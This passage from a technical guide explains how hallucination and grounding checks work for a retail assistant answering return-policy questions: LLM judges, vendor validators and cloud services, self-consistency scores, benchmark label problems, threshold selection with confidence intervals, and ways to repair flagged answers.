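An LLM judge receives the policy and the sentence and must say whether the policy supports the sentence. It can apply the exclusion of sale items to the jacket and should answer "no". *Verifying the Verifiers* found that adding a few worked examples to the judge's prompt improved the verdicts significantly.

If the model's interface gives token probabilities, the pipeline can turn the answer into a score:

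support = *p*(yes) ÷ (*p*(yes) + *p*(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "no" 0.68, with the rest spread over other tokens, the support is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.68) = 0.15. The program should add up variants such as "Yes" and "yes" before dividing. A score lets the shop choose its own threshold, but it may not be more accurate than the model's written answer. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested both methods on about 3,000 claims from biographies. For the one model it tried both ways, comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" did slightly worse than reading the written verdict.

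NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails includes a judge of this kind. According to NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, the library converts the judge's "yes" to 1.0 and "no" to 0.0, and refuses to answer if the score is below 0.5. The check runs only if the developer has set the variable `$check_facts` to true before the reply, which saves money on small talk but makes the check easy to forget. If a reasoning model reaches its token limit before it gives a verdict, the library returns 0.0 and blocks the answer, so the shop could lose good answers until someone raises the limit.

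Răduță and colleagues warn that a judge is prone to the same errors as the model it checks. If the search step fetches a convincing but wrong passage, such as last year's policy, the model and the judge may both accept it.

### Three provenance validators from Guardrails AI

Guardrails AI has built three of these methods into validators, which share the first steps. Each cuts the sources into chunks, by default five sentences long with an overlap of two, and finds the chunks nearest to each piece of the output by embedding. They then score support differently:

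| Validator | Chunks compared | Test for passing |
|---|---|---|
| `ProvenanceEmbeddings` | Nearest ones | Cosine distance below a threshold, 0.8 by default |
| `ProvenanceNLI` | 1 by default | Entailment model's confidence of at least 0.3 by default |
| `ProvenanceLLM` | 3 by default | A language model answers "yes" |

Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so the default threshold of 0.8 in Guardrails AI's *Provenance Embeddings* (2024) accepts any text with a similarity above 0.2. The jacket sentence would almost certainly pass. The usage example sets the threshold at 0.2, which requires a similarity above 0.8, but a sentence that differs from the policy only in its number might still pass. The parameter list describes the threshold as the minimum distance, but it is the maximum.

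Guardrails AI's *Provenance NLI* (2024) uses an entailment model, in the example a version of RoBERTa, although its description ends with a call to a language model, apparently copied from the sister validator. The default confidence of 0.3 is low for a model with three possible verdicts. If that confidence is the probability of "implies", a sentence could pass even when the model rates a contradiction as more likely. The validator also cuts its input at 256 tokens by default. Five long sentences of policy plus a claim can exceed that limit, so the cut could remove exclusions, which often come at the end.

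Guardrails AI's *Provenance LLM* (2024) handles the jacket sentence best in principle, because a capable model can apply the exclusion. Its default judge is GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several years old, and it allows only two tokens for the answer, a limit developers would need to raise for a reasoning model. By default, a reply fails if the judge answers anything other than "yes" or "no". However, the sample code for a passing reply sets `pass_on_invalid` to true, so anyone who copies it will let such replies through.

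`ProvenanceEmbeddings` and `ProvenanceLLM` check one sentence at a time unless the developer chooses the full text. Sentence mode still has the pronoun problem. It also checks "Questions?", which may fail because the policy contains no such statement.

### Grounding services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google

The large cloud companies offer grounding checks as services, so the shop would not need to run a model of its own. They return different results:

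| | Result | Length limits |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A grounding score and a relevance score for the response | 100,000 characters of source, 5,000 of response |
| Microsoft | Grounded or not, with explanations in a slower mode | Depend on the mode |
| Google | A support score for the answer, and citations for each sentence | 200 passages of 10,000 characters, 4,096 words and full stops of answer |

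Amazon's relevance score measures whether the response answers the question. The jacket sentence is relevant but should get a low grounding score. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives an example in which a bank's source document lists 23.99% as the charge for late credit-card payments, but the answer gives it as the transaction charge. The answer is relevant but ungrounded, and simple number matching would have missed the error.

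Developers set a threshold for each score, and the service can block a response that scores below either threshold or only report it. The default tier, Classic, does not support conversations, and it lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and friendly phrasing. The shop would need the Standard tier, for which AWS suggests starting with both thresholds at 0.7. If a developer later updates the guardrail's settings and leaves out the tier, the guardrail switches back to Classic. Text that the developer marks as the source skips Amazon's other checks, including the one for sensitive information, unless the developer marks it for those as well.

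According to Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, developers choose between a fast mode and one that explains each unsupported passage. They also specify whether the text is medical or general, and whether it is a summary or an answer to a question. The service is built for English but accepts other languages. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the answer is 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service flags the 5%, and a correction feature in preview replaces it with 4.5%. The corrected sentence is grounded in the source but omits the date, so a customer who asks years later would get an old rate presented as current.

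In Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, each sentence counts as one claim. The support score is roughly the share of claims that the passages support, so it is closer to an average than a minimum. An answer with two sentences, one of which wrongly adds Brad Pitt to the cast of *Titanic*, scores 0.54. The service can also score each sentence, and the shop should use those scores if it wants a single wrong sentence to fail the answer.

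Google's service recognises that sentences such as "Here is what I found" don't need checking. It also handles the pronoun in "It was released in 1997", but in the sample output that sentence's citation points to a passage that doesn't mention 1997, although another passage gives the release date. A citation therefore doesn't guarantee that the cited text supports the sentence. A second threshold, 0.6 by default, sets how strong a citation must be.

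### Turning a policy into formal rules

The other methods estimate support from the wording. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks instead turn a policy into logical rules and test whether an answer is consistent with them. In the notation that AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes, where `=>` means "if ... then", the shop's policy could look like this:

```text
(=> isSaleItem (not canReturn))
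(=> (not isSaleItem) (= returnWindowDays 30))
(=> (> daysSinceDelivery returnWindowDays) (not canReturn))
(=> (and (not isSaleItem) (<= daysSinceDelivery returnWindowDays))
    canReturn)
```

Language models extract the rules and variables from the policy document, and the shop's staff review them. When an answer comes in, several language models translate the question and the answer into values for the variables. A solver, which is a program for logical proofs, then compares those values with the rules. With correct translations, it should return these results:

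| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can I return my sale jacket? | Yes, within 60 days. | `INVALID`: breaks the first rule |
| My full-price coat came 10 days ago. Can I return it? | Yes. | `VALID` |
| Can I return my full-price coat? | Yes. | `SATISFIABLE`: true after 10 days, false after 40 |
| My full-price coat was a sale item. Can I return it? | Yes. | `IMPOSSIBLE`: the question contradicts itself |

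The `SATISFIABLE` result is particularly useful because it shows which condition the answer left out. The assistant could then ask when the coat arrived.

The solver's proof is reliable only if the translation is accurate. If a customer writes that the coat came "two months ago", the models have to turn that into about 60 days, and AWS advises developers to spell out such conversions in the description of each variable. The service measures how many of its models agree on a translation and reports `TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS` when too few do. This result ranks as worse than `INVALID` in the overall verdict, so a program that reads only that verdict could ask the customer for clarification and miss a rule that the answer broke.

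Rules can express comparisons, fixed categories and conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". They cannot settle whether a coat is in "reasonable condition", and AWS considers the method unsuitable for ambiguous cases and subjective decisions. Exponents and irrational numbers may also be too complex for the solver. A `VALID` result covers only what the variables capture. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note, and the check may approve this if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The shop's rules have no variable for contact details, so the check would also ignore Dana's email address. The service reports text that it recognised as relevant but could not translate, and the program should treat this as a warning.

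The checks handle only US English and complete answers, and they return findings without blocking anything. They suit a returns policy with many interacting conditions. A few lines of ordinary code, like the `fields_agree` function in the format check, could check the shop's two sentences just as well and would have fewer ways to fail.

### When there is no source

When the search step finds nothing, or the question concerns something the shop has never written down, the pipeline can ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This relies on the assumption that guesses will differ each time.

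*HalluScan* (2026) measures agreement between the claims in *K* answers. For each pair of answers, it divides the number of claims they share by the number of different claims in the two together. The error score is 1 minus the average over all pairs:

score = 1 − (2 ÷ (*K*(*K* − 1))) × Σ agreement(*j*, *k*)

Suppose the shop's assistant answers three times without the policy. Two answers say that the customer can return the coat within 30 days, and one says 60. The two matching answers have an agreement of 1, and each shares one claim out of three with the 60-day answer, for an agreement of ⅓. The average over the three pairs is 0.56, so the score is 0.44. *HalluScan* uses five answers, so each check needs several extra calls to the model. NVIDIA's version needs only two extra answers and prompts the model to judge whether the original agrees with them. It can then block the reply or add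 a warning.

Semantic entropy, a related measure, groups answers with the same meaning and calculates −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Three answers of 30 days and two of 60 give 0.67, whereas five identical answers give 0. Two answers usually count as having the same meaning if an entailment model finds that each implies the other. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) replaces that model with embeddings, which are faster, and reports no loss in detecting errors. Embeddings represent numbers poorly, though, so the replacement is riskier for a shop whose answers differ mainly in numbers.

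None of these measures can catch an error that the model repeats every time. Suppose the shop gives only 14 days, but most shops in the model's training data gave 30. The model might answer "30 days" five times out of five. The entropy would then be 0, the same as if the model had given the correct answer all five times.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors in question-answering tests. They drew 15 extra answers for each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They measured how often a detection method gives a wrong answer a higher error score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied from sample to sample, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent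 ones. The drop follows almost from the definition, since self-consistent errors don't vary in meaning, while some correct answers do.

Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. The tests used models from 2024, so current rates may differ.

Rewording the question helps with only some errors. According to *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), errors that change with the prompt suggest guessing, while errors that persist across wordings more likely come from misconceptions or gaps in what the model learned.

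Using a different model to check the answer is more promising. In Tan and colleagues' study, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A second model can therefore expose many mistakes about general knowledge. But neither model's training data can include a change the shop made to its return window last week, so the assistant should decline to answer questions about the shop's rules when the search step finds no policy.

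## Measuring how often a grounding check is wrong

Most published error rates for these methods come from one benchmark, RAGTruth, which Niu and colleagues released in 2024. Each of its 2,965 prompts contains a source and a task: answer an everyday question, summarise a text, or write a text from a structured record. Six models answered every prompt, which gave 17,790 answers. People gave each unsupported span one of four labels, according to whether it conflicts with the source or has no basis in it, and whether the error is evident or subtle (*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). The test set has 2,700 answers, 900 for each task, and the rest are for training detectors.

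The six models are the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. Nobody would build the shop's assistant on these models today, but researchers still run tests on their answers. The main result that Jia and colleagues reported in September 2026 comes from a Llama 2 model. Furumai and colleagues know of no other public benchmark for retrieval systems in which people marked errors finely enough to test token-level detectors. *LEMON* (2026) adds answers from three somewhat newer models, but a language model labelled them, and that model mainly erred by flagging too much.

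The mix of tasks in a test set can also inflate a detector's score. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that errors are much more common in texts written from records. Test figures from Răduță and colleagues imply that about 64% of those texts contain errors, compared with 23% of summaries and 18% of answers to questions. A rule that flagged every text written from records and nothing else, without checking any content, would have a precision of 64%, a recall of 61% and an F1 of 0.63.

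### Missing labels

The people who labelled RAGTruth missed many errors. When other annotators rechecked 408 of the test answers for a version called RAGTruth++, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, then revised the labels for nearly the whole test set and found 1.68 times as many bad answers as before. If the new labels are right and include all the old ones, a perfect detector would score a precision of only about 60% (1 ÷ 1.68) on the old labels.

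The new labels still miss any errors that both the first annotators and a language model overlooked, because two of the researchers reviewed only the 1,546 answers on which the model disagreed with the old labels. A spot check of 70 other answers found few problems. The same team also built one of the detectors it then tested, and that detector relies on a language model too.

### Scoring answers and scoring spans

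A benchmark can count whole answers or marked text. Take the sentence "You can return your sale jacket within 60 days." A person marks "can return" and "60 days", which are 17 characters in total. One detector marks only "60 days", and another marks the whole sentence. If the benchmark counts answers, both are right, because both flagged a bad answer. If it counts characters, they differ:

| Detector marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
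|---|---|---|---|
| "60 days" | 7 of 7 (100%) | 7 of 17 (41%) | 0.58 |
| The whole sentence | 17 of 47 (36%) | 17 of 17 (100%) | 0.53 |

Yu and colleagues scored detectors both ways on their revised labels. Their own detector, RT4CHART, splits an answer into claims and has GPT-4o mini check each claim against parts of the source, then against the whole source.

| | Precision, answers | Recall, answers | Precision, spans | Recall, spans |
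|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 90.7% | 54.5% | 72.7% | 29.4% |
| HHEM | 89.4% | 60.8% | Gives no spans | Gives no spans |
| RT4CHART | 78.1% | 92.0% | 39.9% | 58.6% |

As with personal data, the on-fail action determines which scores matter. A program that deletes the marked words and delivers the rest depends on the span scores, which are much worse. It would leave about 70% of the unsupported text in place if it used LettuceDetect, and about 60% of the text it deleted would be supported if it used RT4CHART.

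### A promise of zero hallucination

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, the paper by Răduță and colleagues, argues that a system can keep false statements from reaching users unnoticed even if its model makes them. It describes six layers of defence. One of them is the matching of numbers and text described in the previous section, and the paper tests a simplified version of it on RAGTruth. The researchers chose the threshold on the training answers and applied it unchanged to the test answers, which is the right way to do it. From the precision, the recall and the share of bad answers, the counts come to roughly this:

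| | Matching on 2,700 test answers |
|---|---|
| Bad answers caught | 793 of 942 (84%) |
| Good answers wrongly flagged | 1,118 of 1,758 (64%) |
| Flags that were right | 793 of 1,911 (41.5%) |
| Bad answers among those accepted | 149 of 789 (19%) |

The check stopped most of the good answers, and nearly one in five of the answers it let through were bad. Its F1 was 0.556. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.517, and the rule that looks only at the task would have scored higher than the check.

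On texts written from records, matching had an F1 of 0.776. Flagging every text would give 0.78, because 64% of them are bad, yet the paper calls matching a strong detector for these texts. Matching does rank them somewhat better than chance. Its AUROC, the probability that a random bad text gets a worse score than a random good one, was 0.667, where guessing gives 0.5. On summaries and answers to questions, its AUROC was about 0.57.

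LLM judges did far better than matching. On the full test set, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an AUROC of 0.846 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.843, compared with 0.640 for matching. Averaging a judge's score with the matching score slightly lowered the AUROC but slightly raised average precision, another measure of ranking. The paper suggests combining the scores so that the stronger signal dominates.

The title of Răduță and colleagues' paper overstates their results, though they acknowledge that containment is not elimination. They tested two of the six layers. They expect the share of errors that escape to be the product of the layers' individual miss rates, which would hold only if the layers missed answers independently. Their case study of an insurer is invented, and even there the hallucination rate ends at 0.08.

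### Rankings across tasks and products

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets in June 2026. Four small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, wrote most of the answers. The methods look for signs that the model was guessing, in repeated answers, token probabilities or the model's internal states. None is a dedicated verifier that compares a finished answer with a source, so the results matter most to a team that has no source to check against. These are the best AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

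| Task | Text only | Token probabilities | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions of several kinds | 73.7 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 71.3 | 73.0 | 80.2 |
| Summaries | 64.4 | 64.4 | 67.7 |
| Mathematics | 81.0 | 79.8 | 84.1 |
| Calls to other programs | 78.8 | 83.2 | 93.2 |

Summaries were the hardest of these for every group of methods. The rankings also changed with the model. PRISM, which reads internal states, scored 80.2 on answers from retrieved documents when Llama 3.1 8B wrote them and 60.3 when Qwen3 8B did. A detector's score with one model is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do with another.

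There are two reasons to treat OpenHalDet's results with caution. First, none of the more than 500 results in the main comparison falls below 50, although over two dozen lie within two points of it. Chance should have put some of the weak detectors there, so the benchmark may reverse a detector's scores whenever they would give a result below 50. Second, GPT-4o mini assigned the labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an LLM judge had an F1 of 0.929 against labels from a language model but 0.692 against labels from people. LLM judges tend to share each other's mistakes. OpenHalDet's detectors work differently, so the distortion is probably smaller in its results.

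Older vendor rankings are of historical interest only. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, from 2025, ranked the company's own `ProvenanceLLM` first with 0.766, ahead of MiniCheck with 0.752, Microsoft's service with 0.648, HHEM with 0.632 and Google's with 0.496. If the score is the share of correct verdicts, each figure is uncertain by about 0.03 because the test had only 693 samples, so the gap between the first two could be chance. The index also lists a latency of 4.27 milliseconds for `ProvenanceLLM`, but the unit is probably seconds, since `ProvenanceLLM` has to call a language model and no such call is that fast.

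### How often models make unsupported claims

The value of a flag depends on how many answers are bad to begin with, as the calculation with 1,000 answers showed. The last column of this table applies that calculation's check, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, to published rates:

| Model and task | Unsupported | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 of 2023, RAGTruth questions | 4.4% of answers | 27% |
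| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Vectara's summaries | 10.4% of summaries | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Vectara's summaries | 10.6% of summaries | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B, clinical summaries | 37.8% of passages | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth questions | 51.2% of answers | 89% |

The two rates of about 10% date from March 2026 and come from a secondary source, Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026). Both models now have successors. Vectara had enlarged its test and made it more difficult, to challenge the strongest models, which helps explain why newer models have higher rates here than GPT-4 has on RAGTruth. The company also sells HHEM, the detector the leaderboard is named after. The clinical rate comes from *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), which used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and counted partly supported passages as unsupported.

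Rates that an automatic detector produces need a correction, because the detector misses some errors and invents others. If *q* is the share of answers it flags, the true share is

*p* = (*q* − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 10.4% of summaries. Then *p* is 0.054 ÷ 0.85, or about 6.4%. If the false-positive rate were 2%, *p* would be 9.5%.

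Models also differ in how often they invent an answer when the source lacks one. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) asked models about people and things that did not exist. GLM-4.5 never invented an answer with 32,000 tokens of source, while Granite-4-Tiny, a much smaller model, invented one 96.3% of the time with 128,000 tokens. Most models invented answers more often as the source got longer. For the shop, a rate of 5% to 15% is a reasonable first guess with a strong model, but it can only find the actual rate by checking its own answers.

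### Where checks go wrong

Grounding checks do worse on long sources. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TRIVIA+, has sources of up to 94,000 characters. An LLM judge's F1 was 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters and 0.62 on those over 5,000, while the F1 of a model trained for the task fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Part of the drop could come from a difference in the share of bad answers between short and long sources, since F1 also depends on that share. The shop's policy is only two sentences long, so it avoids this problem, but a check against forty pages of terms and conditions would face it.

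Splitting a long source into pieces can hide an exclusion, as described earlier, and can also make a correct claim look unsupported. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an answer correctly says that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. The claim follows only from three separate sentences taken together, so a check that reads two neighbouring sentences at a time finds no support. RT4CHART's precision was 64% to 68% with pieces of 15 sentences and about 77% with pieces of 25.

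Arithmetic causes the same problem. If a coat cost €50 and the policy deducts €5 for postage, "You will get €45 back" is right, but 45 appears in neither the order nor the policy. Differences in units also cause false alarms. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) found support for 79% to 86% of claims on four benchmarks but only 67% on a set of short numerical answers. It attributes the gap to differences in units or in the year of the data. Each of these answers contains only two or three claims, so a single mismatch greatly lowers the share that is supported.

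Checks that look for the source's own words fail on reworded text. Word matching wrongly flagged about 38% of the good summaries in RAGTruth. A better check has to determine whether "You have a month" agrees with "30 days", and people may disagree about that too.

Most detectors were trained on prose, which looks different from tables, code and output from other programs. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, 2026) tested detectors on answers from coding agents. The large version of LettuceDetect had a span F1 of 0.17, and LLM judges without special training reached at most 0.22. A small model that Kovács trained on such material reached 0.60. It also scored 81.8% on RAGTruth's answers, so its performance on ordinary text had not dropped much.

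Grounding checks are still poorly tested in languages other than English. RAGTruth is in English, and the one multilingual dataset in OpenHalDet consists of multiple-choice questions. Neither measures how often a check is wrong on German answers about an English policy. A shop with German customers has to label German answers and count them separately.

Finally, people make mistakes when they label. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds, but on average each was still right only about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels per sentence, but a company can get much of the benefit by having two people label separately and then discuss any disagreements.

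### Choosing a threshold from a few hundred answers

A vendor's recommended threshold may not suit the data being checked. At the recommended threshold of 0.5, HHEM raised no false alarms on the 408 answers in RAGTruth++ but caught only 27% of the bad ones. A stricter setting might have caught more.

Suppose the shop draws 400 answers at random from its logs, and two people label them without seeing the check's scores. They find 40 bad answers and 360 good ones. The check gives each answer an error score from 0 to 1, and the shop counts what it would have flagged at three thresholds:

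| Flag from | Bad answers caught | Recall, 95% interval | Good answers flagged | False-positive rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38 of 40 | 83–99% | 72 of 360 | 16–24% |
| 0.5 | 34 of 40 | 71–93% | 36 of 360 | 7–14% |
| 0.7 | 26 of 40 | 50–78% | 11 of 360 | 2–5% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula. For a measured share *s* among *n* answers, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are

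(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The recall intervals are wide because they are based on only 40 answers. At 0.3, the check would accept 290 answers, 2 of them bad. The residual rate is therefore 0.7%, but its interval is 0.2% to 2.5%.

To choose a row, the shop has to compare the cost of a missed error with the cost of a false alarm. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 4 more bad answers and flags 36 more good ones, so it saves money if a miss costs more than nine times as much as a false alarm. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 8 more bad answers and flags 25 more good ones, so it saves money if a miss costs more than about three times as much. If a wrong promise costs the shop €50 in refunds and goodwill and a false alarm takes €2 of staff time, 0.3 is the best of the three.

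Picking the threshold with the highest F1 is common but often a poor choice, because F1 doesn't account for the consequences of each kind of error. A weak detector can get its best F1 by flagging almost everything. Răduță and colleagues chose their threshold this way, and their check flagged 71% of the test answers. Chen and colleagues did the same for SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers. On RAGTruth's questions, it caught about 94% of the bad answers, but only 21% of the answers it flagged were bad.

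The shop should also expect somewhat worse results than its table shows, since it picked the threshold that suited these 400 answers. It can choose the threshold on half of the answers and measure on the other half, but that leaves only about 20 bad answers to measure with. If the check caught 17 of them, the interval for its catch rate would be 64% to 95%. Even if the check caught all 40 of 40 bad answers, its miss rate could still be as high as about 7.5%, using the rule of thumb for 95% confidence (3 ÷ 40).

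Estimating a recall of 85% to within five points takes about 200 bad answers. If one answer in ten is bad, that means labelling about 2,000 answers chosen at random. Planting errors in good answers would be quicker but misleading. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a trained detector had an F1 of 0.996 on a dataset whose wrong answers a model had written on request, but 0.671 on RAGTruth, whose errors occurred naturally.

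The shop can reduce the labeling by labeling every answer that scores above 0.3 and a random tenth of the rest, counting each answer in that tenth as ten. Most of the labeling then goes where bad answers are likely to be. But a single bad answer in the low-scoring sample counts as ten misses, so the shop should label more low-scoring answers if it finds even one.

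## Choosing what to do with a failed answer

When a check flags an answer, the shop's program can ask the model for a new one, which is the subject of the next section. It can also act on the answer it already has. It can withhold the answer, delete the faulty part, replace that part with text from the source, rewrite it, or pass the answer to a member of staff. What each action costs depends on whether the check was right:

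| Action | If the check was right | If the check was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | The customer avoids a false promise but gets no answer | The customer loses a good answer |
| Delete | The error goes, sometimes along with correct words around it | The answer has a gap that the customer may not notice |
| Replace with source text | The customer reads the shop's own words, which may not fit the question | Little harm, if the program picked the right passage |
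| Rewrite | Most of the answer survives, but the new wording may contain a new error | A correct statement may become a false one |
| Pass to staff | The customer gets a correct answer, but later | The customer waits and staff lose time for nothing |

A repair can fail even when the check was right. The first line of the shop's policy allows returns within 30 days, and the second excludes sale items, but the assistant wrote, "You can return your sale jacket within 60 days." If the program deletes "within 60 days", the remaining sentence is still false and no longer has a time limit. If it changes 60 to 30, the number matches the policy, but the customer still can't return the jacket. Replacing the sentence with the first line would also mislead, because the customer would assume that it applies to sale items. Only a repair that uses the second line gets the answer right. The program also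 has to correct the `returnable` field, or the website will still show the "start return" button.

The more false alarms a check raises, the riskier automatic repair becomes. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, the check flagged 135, of which only 40 were bad. If, as in the threshold example, a wrong promise costs the shop €50 and a staff check costs €2, sending all 135 answers to staff costs €270, assuming staff make no mistakes. Rewriting them automatically is cheaper only if at most five of the 135 are wrong afterwards, including both errors the rewriting failed to fix and errors it introduced.

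### Defaults for three kinds of failure

| Failure | Action | If the check was right | If the check was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray email address in `message` | Replace the sentence with the shop's contact line and alert staff | The leak stops and the rest of the answer survives | Dana can't confirm her own address in the chat, but can find it in her account |
| Unsupported figure, such as 60 days | Withhold the message and show the policy passage | The customer gets the correct rule but has to apply it | The passage confirms what the answer said |
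| Missing field, such as `on_sale` | Fill it from the product database, or ask the model again if no record exists | The reply is complete | The schema probably requires something that this case lacks, so the shop should change the schema |

Replacing the sentence that contains the email address is fairly safe because the program can locate the exact characters at fault and the rest of the answer doesn't depend on them. Staff still need the alert because the address may have come from an old support ticket that the search step should not have fetched, and the next reply could reveal something else from the same ticket.

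An unsupported figure is harder to repair because the words around it may also be wrong, as "can return" was in the jacket message. Showing the policy instead avoids the model's wording, and this works when the policy is two sentences long. With forty pages of terms, the program would have to pick a passage and could leave out the exclusion, so the shop should send answers involving larger sums to staff.

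When a field is missing, there is nothing to delete, and filling it with a default value is dangerous. If the program assumed `false` for a missing `on_sale`, the rule against returning sale items would never apply.

### Deleting, replacing and rewriting 916 answers

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three of these actions at Leiden University. They used answers from RAGTruth, the benchmark with human labels described in the previous section, and proceeded as follows:

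1. A detector read the 2,700 test answers and flagged 916. According to the human labels, 740 of these were bad and 176 were clean. The detector missed another 203 bad answers, which therefore never reached the repair stage.
2. A rule-based program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims.
3. A verifier, the language model Qwen 2.5 32B, compared each claim with the full source. It gave 3,014 claims a support score below 0.5, and these went to repair.
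4. The deletion method dropped all 3,014. The replacement method tried the source fragment that overlapped most with the claim. The rewriting method had a smaller model reword the claim.
5. A final check rejected new text if it contained numbers, dates or names that the source lacked, or if the verifier still found it unsupported. A rejected rewrite went to the replacement method, and a rejected replacement led to deletion.
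6. Three language models judged every answer in its original form and after each repair.

The table shows the share of answers in which each judge found unsupported content. Some of these figures are calculated, because the study reports them only as differences.

| | Original | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
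| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

Deletion lowered the judged error rate most but kept the least text, while rewriting lowered the error rate least and kept the most text. The rewriting method still deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims, more than half. It reworded 913 and replaced the other 459 with source text.

Deletion can remove supported claims along with unsupported ones. One answer stated, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the 15 years but not the arrest date, and deletion removed both. Replacement inserted the source's own sentence about the 15 years, and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Deletion would have kept the correct claim if a better splitter had separated the arrest from the possible prison term, so the 64.3% partly reflects a crude splitter.

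Replacement failed badly on a restaurant description. The verifier rejected a claim that the ambience was "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements", and the program replaced it with "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." The new sentence passed the final check because it came from the source, but it replaced praise for the atmosphere with criticism of the menu. The study's measure of kept text counts this replacement as a success. Rewriting did better on a set of browser instructions, where it changed "Default browser section" to "Web browser section", the name in the source.

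**The verifier's false alarms.** Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to human labels. Annotators had marked 1,206 of these as unsupported, and the verifier caught 1,035 of them, a recall of 0.858. It also flagged 1,549 claims that the annotators had not marked as unsupported, so its precision was only 0.401. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would have raised precision to just 0.464 and cut recall to 0.789.

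These figures imply that the verifier flagged about 27% of the sound claims. Answers averaged between eight and nine claims, so most clean answers probably had at least one false alarm. The pipeline edited 83.5% of the answers that people had marked clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.69 claims from each answer it edited. Some of those edits may have been right, because RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors, but how many can't be determined from the study.

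The false alarms may be a bigger problem for a shop assistant than for a tool that writes summaries. The verifier sent 49.6% of claims to repair in question answering, compared with 34.3% in summarization. Its confidence was much lower in question answering, but the threshold was the same for both.

The three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, although in Llama's verdicts the difference between replacement and rewriting could be due to chance. They disagreed widely about how much the repairs helped. Deletion lowered the error rate by 39 percentage points according to Qwen, 26 according to Llama and 4 according to Gemma. Qwen was also the verifier, so it may have favoured text it had already approved.

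Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.07 to 0.48 between pairs of judges. The judges' kappa with the human labels on the original answers was 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma. Gemma found fault with 97.7% of the answers that people had marked clean, so it could hardly detect an improvement.

The ranking of the repairs is more reliable than the percentages, but it doesn't show which repair is best. Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that deleting more text can make a pipeline's hallucination score look arbitrarily good. An empty answer would get a perfect score because it contains no unsupported claims. No reader rated the repaired answers, so the study has no evidence on whether they were complete, fluent or useful.

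The shop should therefore have staff read a sample of repaired answers and record whether each one is fully correct and whether it still answers the customer's question. They should report the results for originally good answers separately, because any damage to those comes from the repair. The Leiden results give little reason to expect that rewriting could cut the shop's bad answers from 40 to five. Even Qwen, whose verdicts improved most, flagged 597 answers as faulty after rewriting, down from 857.

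### Automatic correction from vendors

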